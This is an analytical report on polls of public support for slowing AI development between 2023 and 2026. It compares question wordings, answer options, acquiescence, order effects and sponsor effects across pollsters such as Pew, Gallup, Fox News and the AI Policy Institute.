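Together the two statements drew 108% agreement, so if the two groups with an opinion were the same people, at least 8% agreed with both. A simple model turns this into an estimate of acquiescence. Let a be the share who agree with any statement, and let s be the share of everyone else who really support the regulation. Then

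agreement with "I support" = a + (1 − a)s = 0.71

agreement with "I oppose" = a + (1 − a)(1 − s) = 0.37

Adding the two lines gives 1 + a = 1.08, so a is 0.08. The first line then gives s = 0.63 / 0.92, or about 0.68. Acquiescence therefore raised the published figure by only two or three points, and a clear majority of people with an opinion still favors regulation that slows AI.

The 8% is a net figure. People who disagree with every statement cancel out an equal number who agree with every statement, so the habit of agreeing could be more common than the model's estimate. Some of the 8% may also have read too quickly and missed the word "oppose". The survey's check for inattentive respondents wouldn't have caught people who agree with everything, because the correct answer was "Agree".

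The average answers lead to a similar conclusion. On a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement, Bullock and colleagues report an average of 4.90 for the statement supporting a slowdown and 3.40 for the one opposing it. Reversing the scale for the opposing statement, so that higher numbers mean more support for slowing, turns 3.40 into 4.60. The average adult therefore favored slowing under both wordings, but was not far from the midpoint of 4, and was a third closer to it with the opposing statement.

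Combining the corrections lowers the estimate from 71% to about 56% of all adults, if 68% of people with an opinion support the regulation and 18.6% of adults have no opinion. The 56% is rough because it assumes that the share with no opinion is the same as on the pace question. It still seems a fairer estimate than 71% of how many adults in 2023 would have backed regulation that slows AI.

Pauketat and colleagues interpret their results as support for slowing AI development without stopping it altogether, but the averages only partly support this. On average, respondents gave 4.90 to regulation that slows AI, and only slightly less to a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI (4.66) and a global ban on data centers large enough to train it (4.64). The interpretation could still be right, since a ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave most present uses alone. But the small differences could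 also mean that people were reacting to the general idea of restraint and paid less attention to how severe each measure was.

The AIMS results cannot show whether these views have changed, because the questions on pace and slowing come from a 2023 supplement that Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis describe as a one-time addition. The data published by Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* cover that supplement, a first wave in 2021 and a main wave in 2023.

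### Slower and something else

Some later questions paired slower development with a second benefit, such as regulation or safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that organized the 2023 open letter, reported that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. *Move slow and fix things*, published by the foundation Luminate around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, reported 71% support in Britain for "a slower and safer rollout of the technology".

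Neither figure shows how many people want AI to slow down. Someone who cares only about safety has good reason to accept "slower and safer", and someone who wants strict rules but doesn't mind the speed can accept "slow, heavily regulated". In the British survey, 41% said they knew little or nothing about AI, and they may find the promise of safety easier to judge than the speed. But only 17% said the current pace of development was safe, so a good part of the British unease probably does concern speed.

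The Future of Life Institute also found that half of Americans expected companies to develop AI with the abilities of a human expert under minimal safeguards. Since nearly three quarters want slow and regulated development, this suggests that many people don't expect to get what they want.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful to rapid development. The headline can mislead, because preferring careful development in a trade-off question isn't the same as supporting a slowdown. The AI Policy Institute's later polls don't repeat its July 2023 poll either. Respondents to its June 2024 poll chose between a careful approach and a race to be first, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) come from 1,007 likely voters, a narrower population than the voters polled in 2023.

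### CBS News and YouGov in September 2026

The most recent survey to ask whether AI should be slowed down was conducted by CBS News and YouGov, which polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, with a stated margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes that Americans want to slow the development of AI, but that "very few think AI should be stopped completely".

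That summary could mean either that a large majority favored slowing or that slowing was only the most popular answer and many people preferred to leave things as they are. It shows more clearly that few people want a full stop, which agrees with what Public First found in March 2023, when 24% called a ban on new AI research a good idea and 48% a bad one.

Offering the option of stopping AI development may have increased support for slowing it. Public First's question had slowing at one end and the present pace in the middle. When stopping is also an option, slowing becomes the moderate answer, which may attract people without a firm view. A poll could test this by offering the option of stopping to only half its respondents.

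Most respondents in the CBS News poll also thought that the United States needs to develop AI to stay competitive, and that it must do so faster than China. Someone can hold that view and still want a slowdown if they want every country to slow down while their own stays ahead. Others may have answered each question separately, without weighing one wish against the other. The poll also found hope for medical and scientific breakthroughs, and more respondents wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

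## Surveys that make people choose between careful and fast

In seven polls between June 2024 and September 2026, about 75% to 81% of Americans surveyed chose careful AI development over fast development, or safety over innovation. That range is much narrower than for questions about slowing AI, where support ran from 33% to 82% in 2023 alone. But the benefits and drawbacks attached to each option varied widely between polls, and some pollsters described the careful option in terms few people would reject.

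### A cost on each side

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked a nationally representative sample of adults what the government should prioritize. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly. Another 9% wanted it to develop capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure.

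Someone who cares about the rules but doesn't mind the speed could choose the first option without wanting slower AI. "Maintain" also suggests that the rules already exist, so the careful option changes nothing and the fast option takes a protection away. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, so an option that reduces those rules was unlikely to do well. The poll didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep.

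Gallup and its partner repeated the study in June 2026 with 3,152 adults. Gallup's summary of the results, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers knowledge, training and trust, but has no new figure for the choice between rules and speed. It does report that trust in AI had hardly changed since 2025. This is a weak hint that the 80% support for rules may have held, because in 2025 people who chose speed were more likely to trust AI to make fair decisions (56%) than those who chose rules (30%).

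A 2025 poll by Axios and the polling company Harris asked about companies instead of the government. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and avoid errors from the start, even if that delays breakthroughs. Another 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that causes mistakes. The two figures add up to 100%, so the poll probably didn't offer a middle answer or "not sure".

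This poll's careful option combines a slow pace with a good outcome, so respondents who think companies can work slowly and still get things wrong had no way to say so. The poll's results closely match those of Pew's 2022 question about AI in health care, which also linked speed to harm and reported no middle answer.

Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026 what AI regulation should prioritize. 80% chose "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" and 19% chose "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" (Fox News, 2026). Fox varied the order of the two options, and if someone answered "both", the interviewer replied, "Well, if you had to pick". The 80% therefore includes an unknown number of people who would have preferred not to choose.

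The downsides in Fox's question are unequal. Slower innovation is a distant delay for most voters, while an increased risk to the public could affect them personally. Asking about regulation also favors the first option, because most people think regulation is for protecting the public. Someone who wants rapid AI development with few rules might still say those rules should protect the public. Fox had also just asked voters how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation, and 78% had called it extremely or very urgent.

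### When the reason for speed is a lead over other countries

The most common political argument for fast development is that the United States must stay ahead of China. Three pollsters built this argument into their questions in different ways.

In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group behind the July 2023 poll, surveyed 1,040 Americans, with a stated margin of error of 3.4 points. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option was described as a way to prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A company could do that without slowing its research, by withholding only the dangerous tools. The fast option included no explanation of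 what the country would gain from being first.

The cautious option had much less support in another question from the same survey. Half of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 27% chose neither.

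The careful option in that question is far more demanding because it would require the United States to impose limits on other countries. Voters who want care at home may doubt that Washington could do this or think that it shouldn't try. The fast option also offers a clearer benefit. Either difference could explain why support for restraint was about 25 points lower, and the poll doesn't separate their effects. But the drop didn't turn into support for the fast option, which got only 23%.

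From 12 to 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority for U.S. policy on AI development should be. Of these, 19% chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 1% didn't know (Fox News, 2025).

Each option gives a goal and a reason for it, but neither mentions a downside or uses the word "slow", so a voter could choose careful development and expect it to be just as quick. The Fox News article on the poll nevertheless described some groups as more likely to "support a slower pace".

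The fast option also implies that the United States has a lead to maintain, which many Americans doubt. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of adults (2026), 36% thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 12% said the country was moving ahead of others, 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 32% were unsure. People who think China leads might read Fox's option as a promise to catch up or dismiss it as out of date. If many dismissed it, the question understated support for competing with China.

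Of these pollsters, Change Research attached the most serious drawback to the careful option: China might take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters the company polled in April 2026 still preferred stricter rules. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. A majority can be anything above half, so these results are better evidence of which side is larger than of how much larger it is.

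Americans value a lead in AI when they don't have to trade it for something else. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development, so at least 59% held both views.

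RAND's conclusion and the Fox result are compatible because a voter can have several top priorities, and Fox asked for only one. Together, they suggest that most people who want the country to lead in AI would not put that ahead of being careful, which is also how Swartz reads the Change Research surveys.

### The options side by side

The table covers the five polls whose answer options are known in most detail. The AI Policy Institute's row gives shares by party because those are the figures TIME reported.

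| Poll | Who would act | Cost of the careful option | Cost of the fast option | Careful | Fast | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | The country | None stated | None stated, but the careful option mentions terrorists | 75% of each party | not reported | not reported |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | The government | Slower development | Fewer rules on safety and data security | 80% | 9% | 11% |
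| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Companies | Later breakthroughs | Mistakes | 77% | 23% | none |
| Fox News, December 2025 | U.S. policy | None stated | None stated | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation | Slower innovation | More risk to the public | 80% | 19% | under 0.5% |

Gallup and Fox both found 80% in favor of care, but Gallup's respondents were probably more firmly on that side than Fox's voters, perhaps because Gallup's fast option meant losing existing rules. Gallup let people say they were unsure, and 11% did. If Gallup had pressed them and all had chosen speed, its result would have been 80% to 20%, almost exactly Fox's. If they had divided as everyone else did, it would have been 90% to 10%.

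Another difference is that Gallup's survey asked what the government should prioritize, while the Axios poll offered "slowly" without mentioning the government. A person who distrusts the government might want companies to take their time but not want officials to make them do so. About the same share chose the careful option in both, which suggests, as the AIMS survey did, that distrust of government doesn't strongly affect these answers.

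### Whether people accept the costs

Supporters of caution can argue that these polls come closer to real policy choices than questions about pace do, because respondents learn what they would give up. A majority chose care each time, even though the stated downsides included slower progress in capabilities, later breakthroughs, slower innovation and possibly losing the lead to China. In the Axios poll, 23% chose speed even though that option mentioned mistakes, so some respondents were willing to pick the less attractive option.

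Polls that state no cost give similar results. In *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 to 16 September 2026, 76% said they prioritized safety most when it came to AI, 12% said innovation and 11% weren't sure. If the costs of care put many people off, support for care should be lower in polls that state them. It was 77% to 80% in the Gallup, Axios and May 2026 Fox polls, which did. The same week as *Trump and AI*, a CBS News and YouGov poll found that most adults wanted both companies and the government to be responsible for managing AI.

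A less flattering explanation for the similarity is that respondents barely noticed the downsides of going slowly. "Slower innovation" harms nobody in particular. People would feel a delay in breakthroughs if they had to wait two more years for a treatment, but the Axios question mentioned no treatment or length of delay. The downsides of speed were more alarming, and some, such as mistakes, are things almost nobody wants. If a pollster asked whether airlines should fly safely even if flights run late, or on time even if more planes crash, nearly everyone would choose safety. That wouldn't show that they want flights to run later than they do now.

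Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question only partly tests the trade-off, because people accepted or rejected a single proposal and the only argument they heard against it was an unspecified delay. In the same poll, 81% put safety before the pursuit of innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which adds that it is unclear how people ranked staying ahead of China against safety. At least half of adults must both put safety before innovation and think staying ahead of China is important.

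A pollster could best settle the argument by varying only how much people would give up for care. One random group could be told that being careful would delay new medicines by one year, and another that it would delay them by ten. If both groups gave the same answer, the length of the delay wasn't affecting their choice. None of these polls did this. Support for restraint fell to 50% on the AI Policy Institute's second question, which suggests that people do respond when restraint becomes harder or the benefit of speed more concrete, but that question changed too much at once to serve as a test.

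Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no rules, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Many of the voters who chose the ban over no rules must have chosen standards over the ban. A majority in a forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, but they may not want either.

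### Which question is fairest

A fair trade-off question would give each side a real and about equally serious drawback, describe neither side in flattering terms, and let people say they don't know. It would also keep to one subject, so that people who choose care over speed aren't doing so because of something else included in that option.

Gallup's question comes closest to a balanced choice between careful and fast. One option gives up some speed to keep rules, and the other gives up some rules to gain speed. Neither side is labeled careful or reckless, and people could say they were unsure. The question's main weaknesses are that it implies rules are already in place and adds data security, which people may value for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI.

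One could reasonably prefer the December Fox question instead, because it is the only one in the table that includes the strongest political argument for speed and doesn't attach any harm to it. But "careful" is a flattering word, and one option is about a lead over other countries while the other is about risks at home, so a voter who wants both has to guess which one Fox meant to test. The May Fox question is better structured because it gives a drawback for each option, but "increases risks to the public" is much harder to accept than "slows innovation". The Axios question is the least balanced, because it links care with success and speed with mistakes.

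Gallup's 2025 result supports the conclusion that about 80% of American adults would not give up safety rules to get AI faster. To measure support for slower development itself, a pollster could ask something like this invented question: "Should AI development slow down, even if new medicines arrive later, or continue at its present speed, even if companies find some safety problems only after release?" If "not sure" were also an option, support for slowing down would probably be below 80%, because people content with the present speed could choose an answer that matches their view.

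### Why more people choose care than say "too fast"

Fox News has asked both kinds of question. In its January 2026 poll, 59% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, while 80% chose care in its December 2025 and May 2026 polls. All three polls used the same two polling firms, the same kind of voter file and the same mix of telephone and online interviews, and hardly anyone answered "don't know" in any of them. For changing opinion to explain the 21-point gap, concern would have had to fall sharply in January and recover fully by May.

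The middle answer in the pace question, which 33% of voters chose, better explains the gap. Suppose everyone who said "too quickly" in January would also have chosen care. Then 21 points of the support for care must have come from the other 41% of voters. If the 6% who said "too slowly" all preferred speed, those 21 points came from the 35% who said the pace was right or didn't answer, so about three in five of them preferred care. They resemble the 150 people in the earlier hypothetical who thought the pace was about right but saw no reason to vote against care. The estimate is rough because Fox interviewed different voters in each poll. The share would also be higher than three in five if some of those who said "too quickly" preferred to race China.

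Two polls from the same week in September 2026 show a similar gap. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety first. The interviews took place on almost the same days, so events can't explain the 17-point difference, though differences in method could explain some of it.

The lack of a middle answer isn't the whole explanation. In the same September poll, Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies in the U.S. should do, including continuing at the current pace. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down, so 77% chose less speed. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% wanted them to continue at the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up. In Public First's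 March 2023 poll, which also offered the current pace, only 33% chose slowing down.

Opinion may have moved a lot in those three and a half years. But Quinnipiac's first two options also included a reason, having time to evaluate safety, which alone could have attracted people who had no complaint about speed. That wording probably also explains why 30% chose to stop. A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but stopping until someone has checked that a system is safe is a much smaller demand. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found just under two thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause until safety is proven. That is about twice Quinnipiac's 30%, probably because the institute's respondents could support both a pause and slow development, while Quinnipiac's had to choose one.

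## Tests of how wording and sampling change the answer

In a forced-choice question, support for the cautious option can depend heavily on which alternative the pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute showed this in June 2026, when it asked 1,007 likely voters about one proposal twice, each time against a different alternative.

### The same ban against two alternatives

A temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved such systems safe, got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. The description of the ban is almost word for word the same both times in the AI Policy Institute's toplines. "No regulation" meant that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Guardrails meant that companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, including the use of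 AI to make bioweapons.

If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. In a single question with all three options, the ban could have been the first choice of at most 21%, because anyone who ranks it first should also pick it against either alternative. Likewise, no regulation could have been the first choice of at most 8%, the share it got against guardrails.

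The institute ran the same comparison on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to allow no new ones in their community. With guardrails added to the alternative, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centers. The ban was worded identically in both questions, and support for it fell by 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

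The ban on data centers kept two thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one third. The guardrails in the data-center question covered safety, security, transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs. A likely reason for the difference is that guardrails address the main worry about powerful AI, that it could do something terrible, but not what people may dislike about a nearby data center, such as its noise or electricity use.

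The institute's July 2023 question about slowing AI also offered only two options, and 72% chose slowing down over going faster. If a third option had cut that support by a third to two thirds, as the guardrails option did for the two bans, it would have fallen to between 24% and 48%. Public First's March 2023 survey, which also let people choose the current pace, found 33% support for slowing down, within that range. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 survey, 77% favored less speed, far above the range, although both of the slower options included time to evaluate safety.

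A January 2024 poll of 1,000 adults by the research company Verasight supports the lower figures. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports answers on a seven-point scale from speeding up to slowing down. On the slower side were 47% of respondents, with 24% on the faster side and 29% at the midpoint. Leaving out the people at the midpoint raises the slower side to 66%, so whether a clear majority supports slowing AI depends on whether the pollster counts them.

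### Whether the alternative caused the whole drop

The AI Policy Institute reports that it gave random parts of its sample different wordings on some subjects, but its toplines don't show a split. The toplines mark questions that only some voters answered, such as the one about 2024 vote choice, which went to 823 people. The questions about bans have no such note, so every voter probably answered all of them. If so, comparing the results shows how the same voters answered different questions, and is not a randomized experiment.

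The 19-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance under either design. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, matches a simple random sample of about 540. Even if only a third of the voters had seen each data-center question, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points.

An effect from the order of the questions is harder to rule out. Before voters chose between the ban and guardrails, they chose between guardrails and no regulation, and 78% picked guardrails. Some of them may have picked guardrails again to be consistent, which would make support for the ban look lower than it is.

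The order of the answers could have had the opposite effect. The toplines list each ban second when the alternative is unregulated and first when the alternative has guardrails. In online surveys, inattentive people tend to choose the first option. If voters saw the options in the printed order, the bans had an advantage in the questions where they did worse. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured that advantage for Pew in a sample from Cint, the company that also supplied the institute's panels. Across 13 questions, moving an answer from second place to first added 7 points on average, or 3 after Mercer removed people who failed trap questions. Correcting for an advantage of 3 to 7 points would make the drop for data centers 22 to 26 points instead of 19.

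### Asking the 2023 pause question again

Surveys have retested the question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development more than any other question about slowing AI. YouGov (2023) found 69% support on 3 April with a question that quoted the technology leaders' letter but none of its critics.

In a second poll, from 7 to 11 April, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. A plain version with no arguments got 57% support (some accounts round this to 58%) and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%, and a version that added the critics' view got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried. The results support that conclusion for large effects, but only about 333 people saw each version. The margin of error on the difference between two versions is therefore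 about 7.5 points, so the poll could easily have missed an effect of 4 or 5 points.

Support for a pause under the original wording fell 8 points between the two polls, more than the difference between any two versions in the experiment. By the second poll, news of the letter was a week older and different questions came before the one about a pause. Respondents in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the second had considered nine ways humanity might end, which would probably make a pause more popular. Support fell anyway, which suggests that the news had been raising it, though differences between the samples may also have contributed.

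Rethink Priorities repeated the question later that month with several changes. It referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, added a short statement of other technology leaders' opposing view, and offered a neutral answer. It recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the 2,444 usable responses to the population. It estimated that 51% were in favor, 25% were against, 20% were neutral, and 4% didn't know. Support was 9 points lower than in YouGov's version that included the critics and 18 points lower than in YouGov's first result.

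Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support, but in YouGov's experiment, adding the critics moved support by only one point. The neutral answer doesn't explain much either, since about 20% took no side in YouGov's version with the critics, compared with 24% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Most of the difference was higher opposition, which could be due to differences between Prolific's members and YouGov's.

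Rethink Priorities' Prolific sample was more optimistic about AI than Monmouth University's sample, but it was also more supportive of regulation. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 70% said a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, compared with 55% on a very similar Monmouth question in January 2023. The share expecting AI to do more good than harm was 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 9% in Monmouth's. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm. The 9-point difference on the pause is modest next to these gaps of 15 and 39 points.

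No pollster appears to have published a randomized test of a pace question. Besides YouGov's experiment, the closest is an older one by GovAI, a research center on AI policy, which asked 2,000 people whether AI should be carefully managed, with the term varied between "AI", "robots", and both. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that changing the term made no difference. But few people would object to careful management of almost anything, so a difference was unlikely to show up.

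Pew Research Center could run a much better test by giving half of its panel members a different version of the pace question. The questionnaire for its February 2026 survey already includes a step that randomly assigns members to one of two forms. With that split, Pew could detect a difference of about 3 points.

### How large the known effects are

Survey researchers have measured several of these effects on other subjects, and acquiescence is one of the smaller ones. In Mercer's sample of 11,114 adults, 7% answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, close to the 8% in Pew's earlier test of opt-in samples. Suppose 7% of respondents agree with every statement about AI and 60% of the rest sincerely agree with a particular one. The published figure would be 7 + 0.93 × 60, or about 63%, which is 3 points too high. The AIMS survey's reverse-worded statement pointed to an effect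 of about the same size. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* raises the same problem with surveys that ask people whether they agree with false claims.

In the institute's June survey, the habit would have added only a point or so to the 82% to 86% who agreed with statements about keeping AI under control. A bigger problem is that one statement is double-barreled. It claims there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and also calls on Congress to address it, so a voter who accepts the second part but doubts the first has no good answer.

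Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives examples of larger question-order effects. In 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% if they hadn't. Another experiment found 66% in favor of Republican leaders working with Barack Obama, but 81% when people had first been asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. The effects in Pew's examples range from 6 to 15 points, but Pew probably chose striking examples, so typical effects may be smaller. YouGov's two polls in April 2023 also asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and about 46% were concerned in both, even though the earlier questions had changed completely.

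Mentioning a downside can change the answer even more. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 25 points lower, at 43%. Support for caution on AI might also drop if trade-off questions named more serious downsides than the mild ones they usually mention.

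Opt-in panels had an average error of 5.8 points in Pew's tests, but the errors varied widely. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) reports that 51% of the results from opt-in samples were off by more than 5 points on average, compared with 11% for probability-based panels. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points, but did well at estimating how people voted in 2020.

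Careless respondents don't always inflate a majority. In Mercer's study, 18% of respondents claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. If 18% of a sample chose at random between two answers and 70% of the rest chose caution, the poll would show 66% support for caution, which is slightly too low. This doesn't hold if careless people favor the first answer or say yes to everything, as Mercer found many do.

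### A rough allowance for questions about AI

The table collects these sizes. The figure for the missing "don't know" option comes from the experiment by Elkjær and Wlezien.

| Feature of the poll | Size of the effect | Effect on reported support for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No "don't know" option | 8.5 points | Raises it |
| No middle answer | 19 points on Verasight's scale | Raises it |
| Agree-disagree format on an opt-in panel | About 3 points | Raises it |
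| Answer listed first on an opt-in panel | 3 to 7 points | Raises it if caution comes first |
| Earlier questions | 6 to 15 points in Pew's examples | Either way |
| Opt-in sample | 5.8 points on average, against 2.6 for a probability panel | Either way |
| A vivid cost attached to caution | 25 points in the Iraq example | Lowers it |

Adding up all the rows would exaggerate the uncertainty, since no poll has every feature and some of the effects cancel out. Errors that could go either way combine in the same way as independent margins of error. For a pace question on an opt-in panel, with an order effect of 6 points, the allowance is

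√(6² + 5.8²) ≈ 8 points

For a probability panel it is between 6 and 7 points. Subtracting 8 points from the 65% who answered "too quickly" in YouGov's poll at the end of May leaves 57%. Subtracting 6.5 points from Fox's 59%, the lowest of the five results from 2026, leaves about 52%. An order effect of 15 points would take Pew's 63% below half, but only if it lowered the figure, and it would have to be as large as the biggest effect in Pew's examples.

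The allowance matters more for the other kinds of question. Adding a middle answer to a two-option direction question would lower support by up to 19 points, which could take the 72% from July 2023 down to 53%. Mentioning a downside as vivid as the one in the Iraq question could lower support on a trade-off question from 80% to 55%. The 55% is a guess, because no published poll on AI has attached such a downside to careful development.

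### Whether the sponsor matters

The AI Policy Institute describes itself in its June report as a source of independent research and polling, but it campaigns for caution, so its polls might be expected to find more public support for caution than those by Pew, AP-NORC or Gallup.

The next table compares the institute's June results with other organizations' results on similar subjects. The wording differs within each pair. The percentage for the cautious side comes first.

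| Subject | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Another pollster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules, against fewer or none | 78% to 8% | Gallup, 2025: 80% to 9% |
| Temporary halt to more powerful AI | 63% to 17% | Verasight, 2025: 67% to 16% |
| More concerned or more excited | 56% to 18% | Pew, June 2026: 52% to 9% |
| Working with other countries on AI, independents only | 60% to 16% | Fox News, May 2026: 50% to 50% |

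Support was about the same in both surveys, although Gallup's respondents had to accept slower development to keep the rules and the institute's question mentioned no downside. The Verasight figure comes from *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults that Verasight funded itself. It asked about pausing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place.

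The institute found 4 points more concern than Pew Research Center (2026) but also twice as much excitement, so concern leads excitement by slightly more in Pew's results. The institute's middle answer was "totally neutral", while Pew's was "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. The institute had also just asked voters about losing control of AI and a guaranteed "off switch", which could have raised concern.

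The polls differ most on international cooperation, probably in large part because of their question formats. The institute asked whether people supported shared safety standards. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that Fox's poll instead offered a choice between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and that independents split evenly. Among Republicans, 49% supported shared standards in the institute's poll, but 6 in 10 preferred to act independently in Fox's.

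On this evidence, the institute's numbers aren't clearly out of line with those of pollsters who don't campaign on AI. The effect of sponsorship is easier to see in how the institute summarizes its results. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* claims majority support for data centers with guardrails, but 47% of voters in its poll opposed a ban. In another question, 73% chose regulated data centers over unregulated ones, but voters had no option to reject both. If everyone answered both questions, at least 11% of voters chose regulated data centers in that question and a ban when one was offered.

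In its defense, the institute published results that weaken the case for a ban, and its report interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition. But it presents mandatory standards more favorably than any other policy, and they look moderate next to a ban.

The report's main defense is that it asked about federal oversight in eight ways, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for government safety testing, in a question that mentioned the risks of too much government influence and slower AI development. It was highest when the choice was between guardrails and no regulation. That question included no argument against guardrails, although the report says it paired each option with its strongest objection. The eight questions also describe different policies, from a choice between voluntary and required review to government-led standards,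 so the range reflects both wording and people's views of the policies. The results support the claim that most voters want some oversight, but none of the questions asked whether AI development should slow down.

The institute also says that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and that the results were close, but its report gives no figures. Because the wording was identical, the repeat tested only the sample. YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel, so a close match can't rule out errors that opt-in panels share.

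## Repeated surveys and change from 2023 to 2026

Changing a question's wording can move a survey result by 10 or 20 points, so only a series in which one pollster repeats the same question to the same population can show whether opinion has changed. Hardly any such series cover the pace of AI, and no long-running one covers slowing it down. Several cover general attitudes to AI, some of them going back to 2023 or earlier.

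### Two starting points, two opposite trends

In August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% favored slowing AI down. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing "too quickly". Comparing the two seems to show a nine-point fall in support for caution, but the polls measured different opinions.

But the two polls differed in the kind of question, the answer options, the population and the type of sample, so the gap could have appeared without anyone changing their mind.

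The trend reverses if it starts from the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, in which 48.9% said "too fast". Pew's 63% is 14 points higher. This is the better comparison, because both surveys asked about pace and let people say that it was fine or that they weren't sure. Combining the earlier rough allowances for an opt-in panel (8 points) and a probability panel (6.5 points) gives √(8² + 6.5²), or about 10 points, so differences in method may not explain the whole rise. This weakly suggests that more people came to see AI as too fast after 2023, but the evidence is only one survey from each of two pollsters.

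### How short the record on pace is

Pew Research Center has published one reading of its question on the pace of AI, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Fox News (2026) gave no earlier figure to compare with its January result on pace, but it did report that voters' lack of faith in the government's ability to regulate AI had been largely consistent since 2023. Labow gives no earlier figure for AP-NORC's question either.

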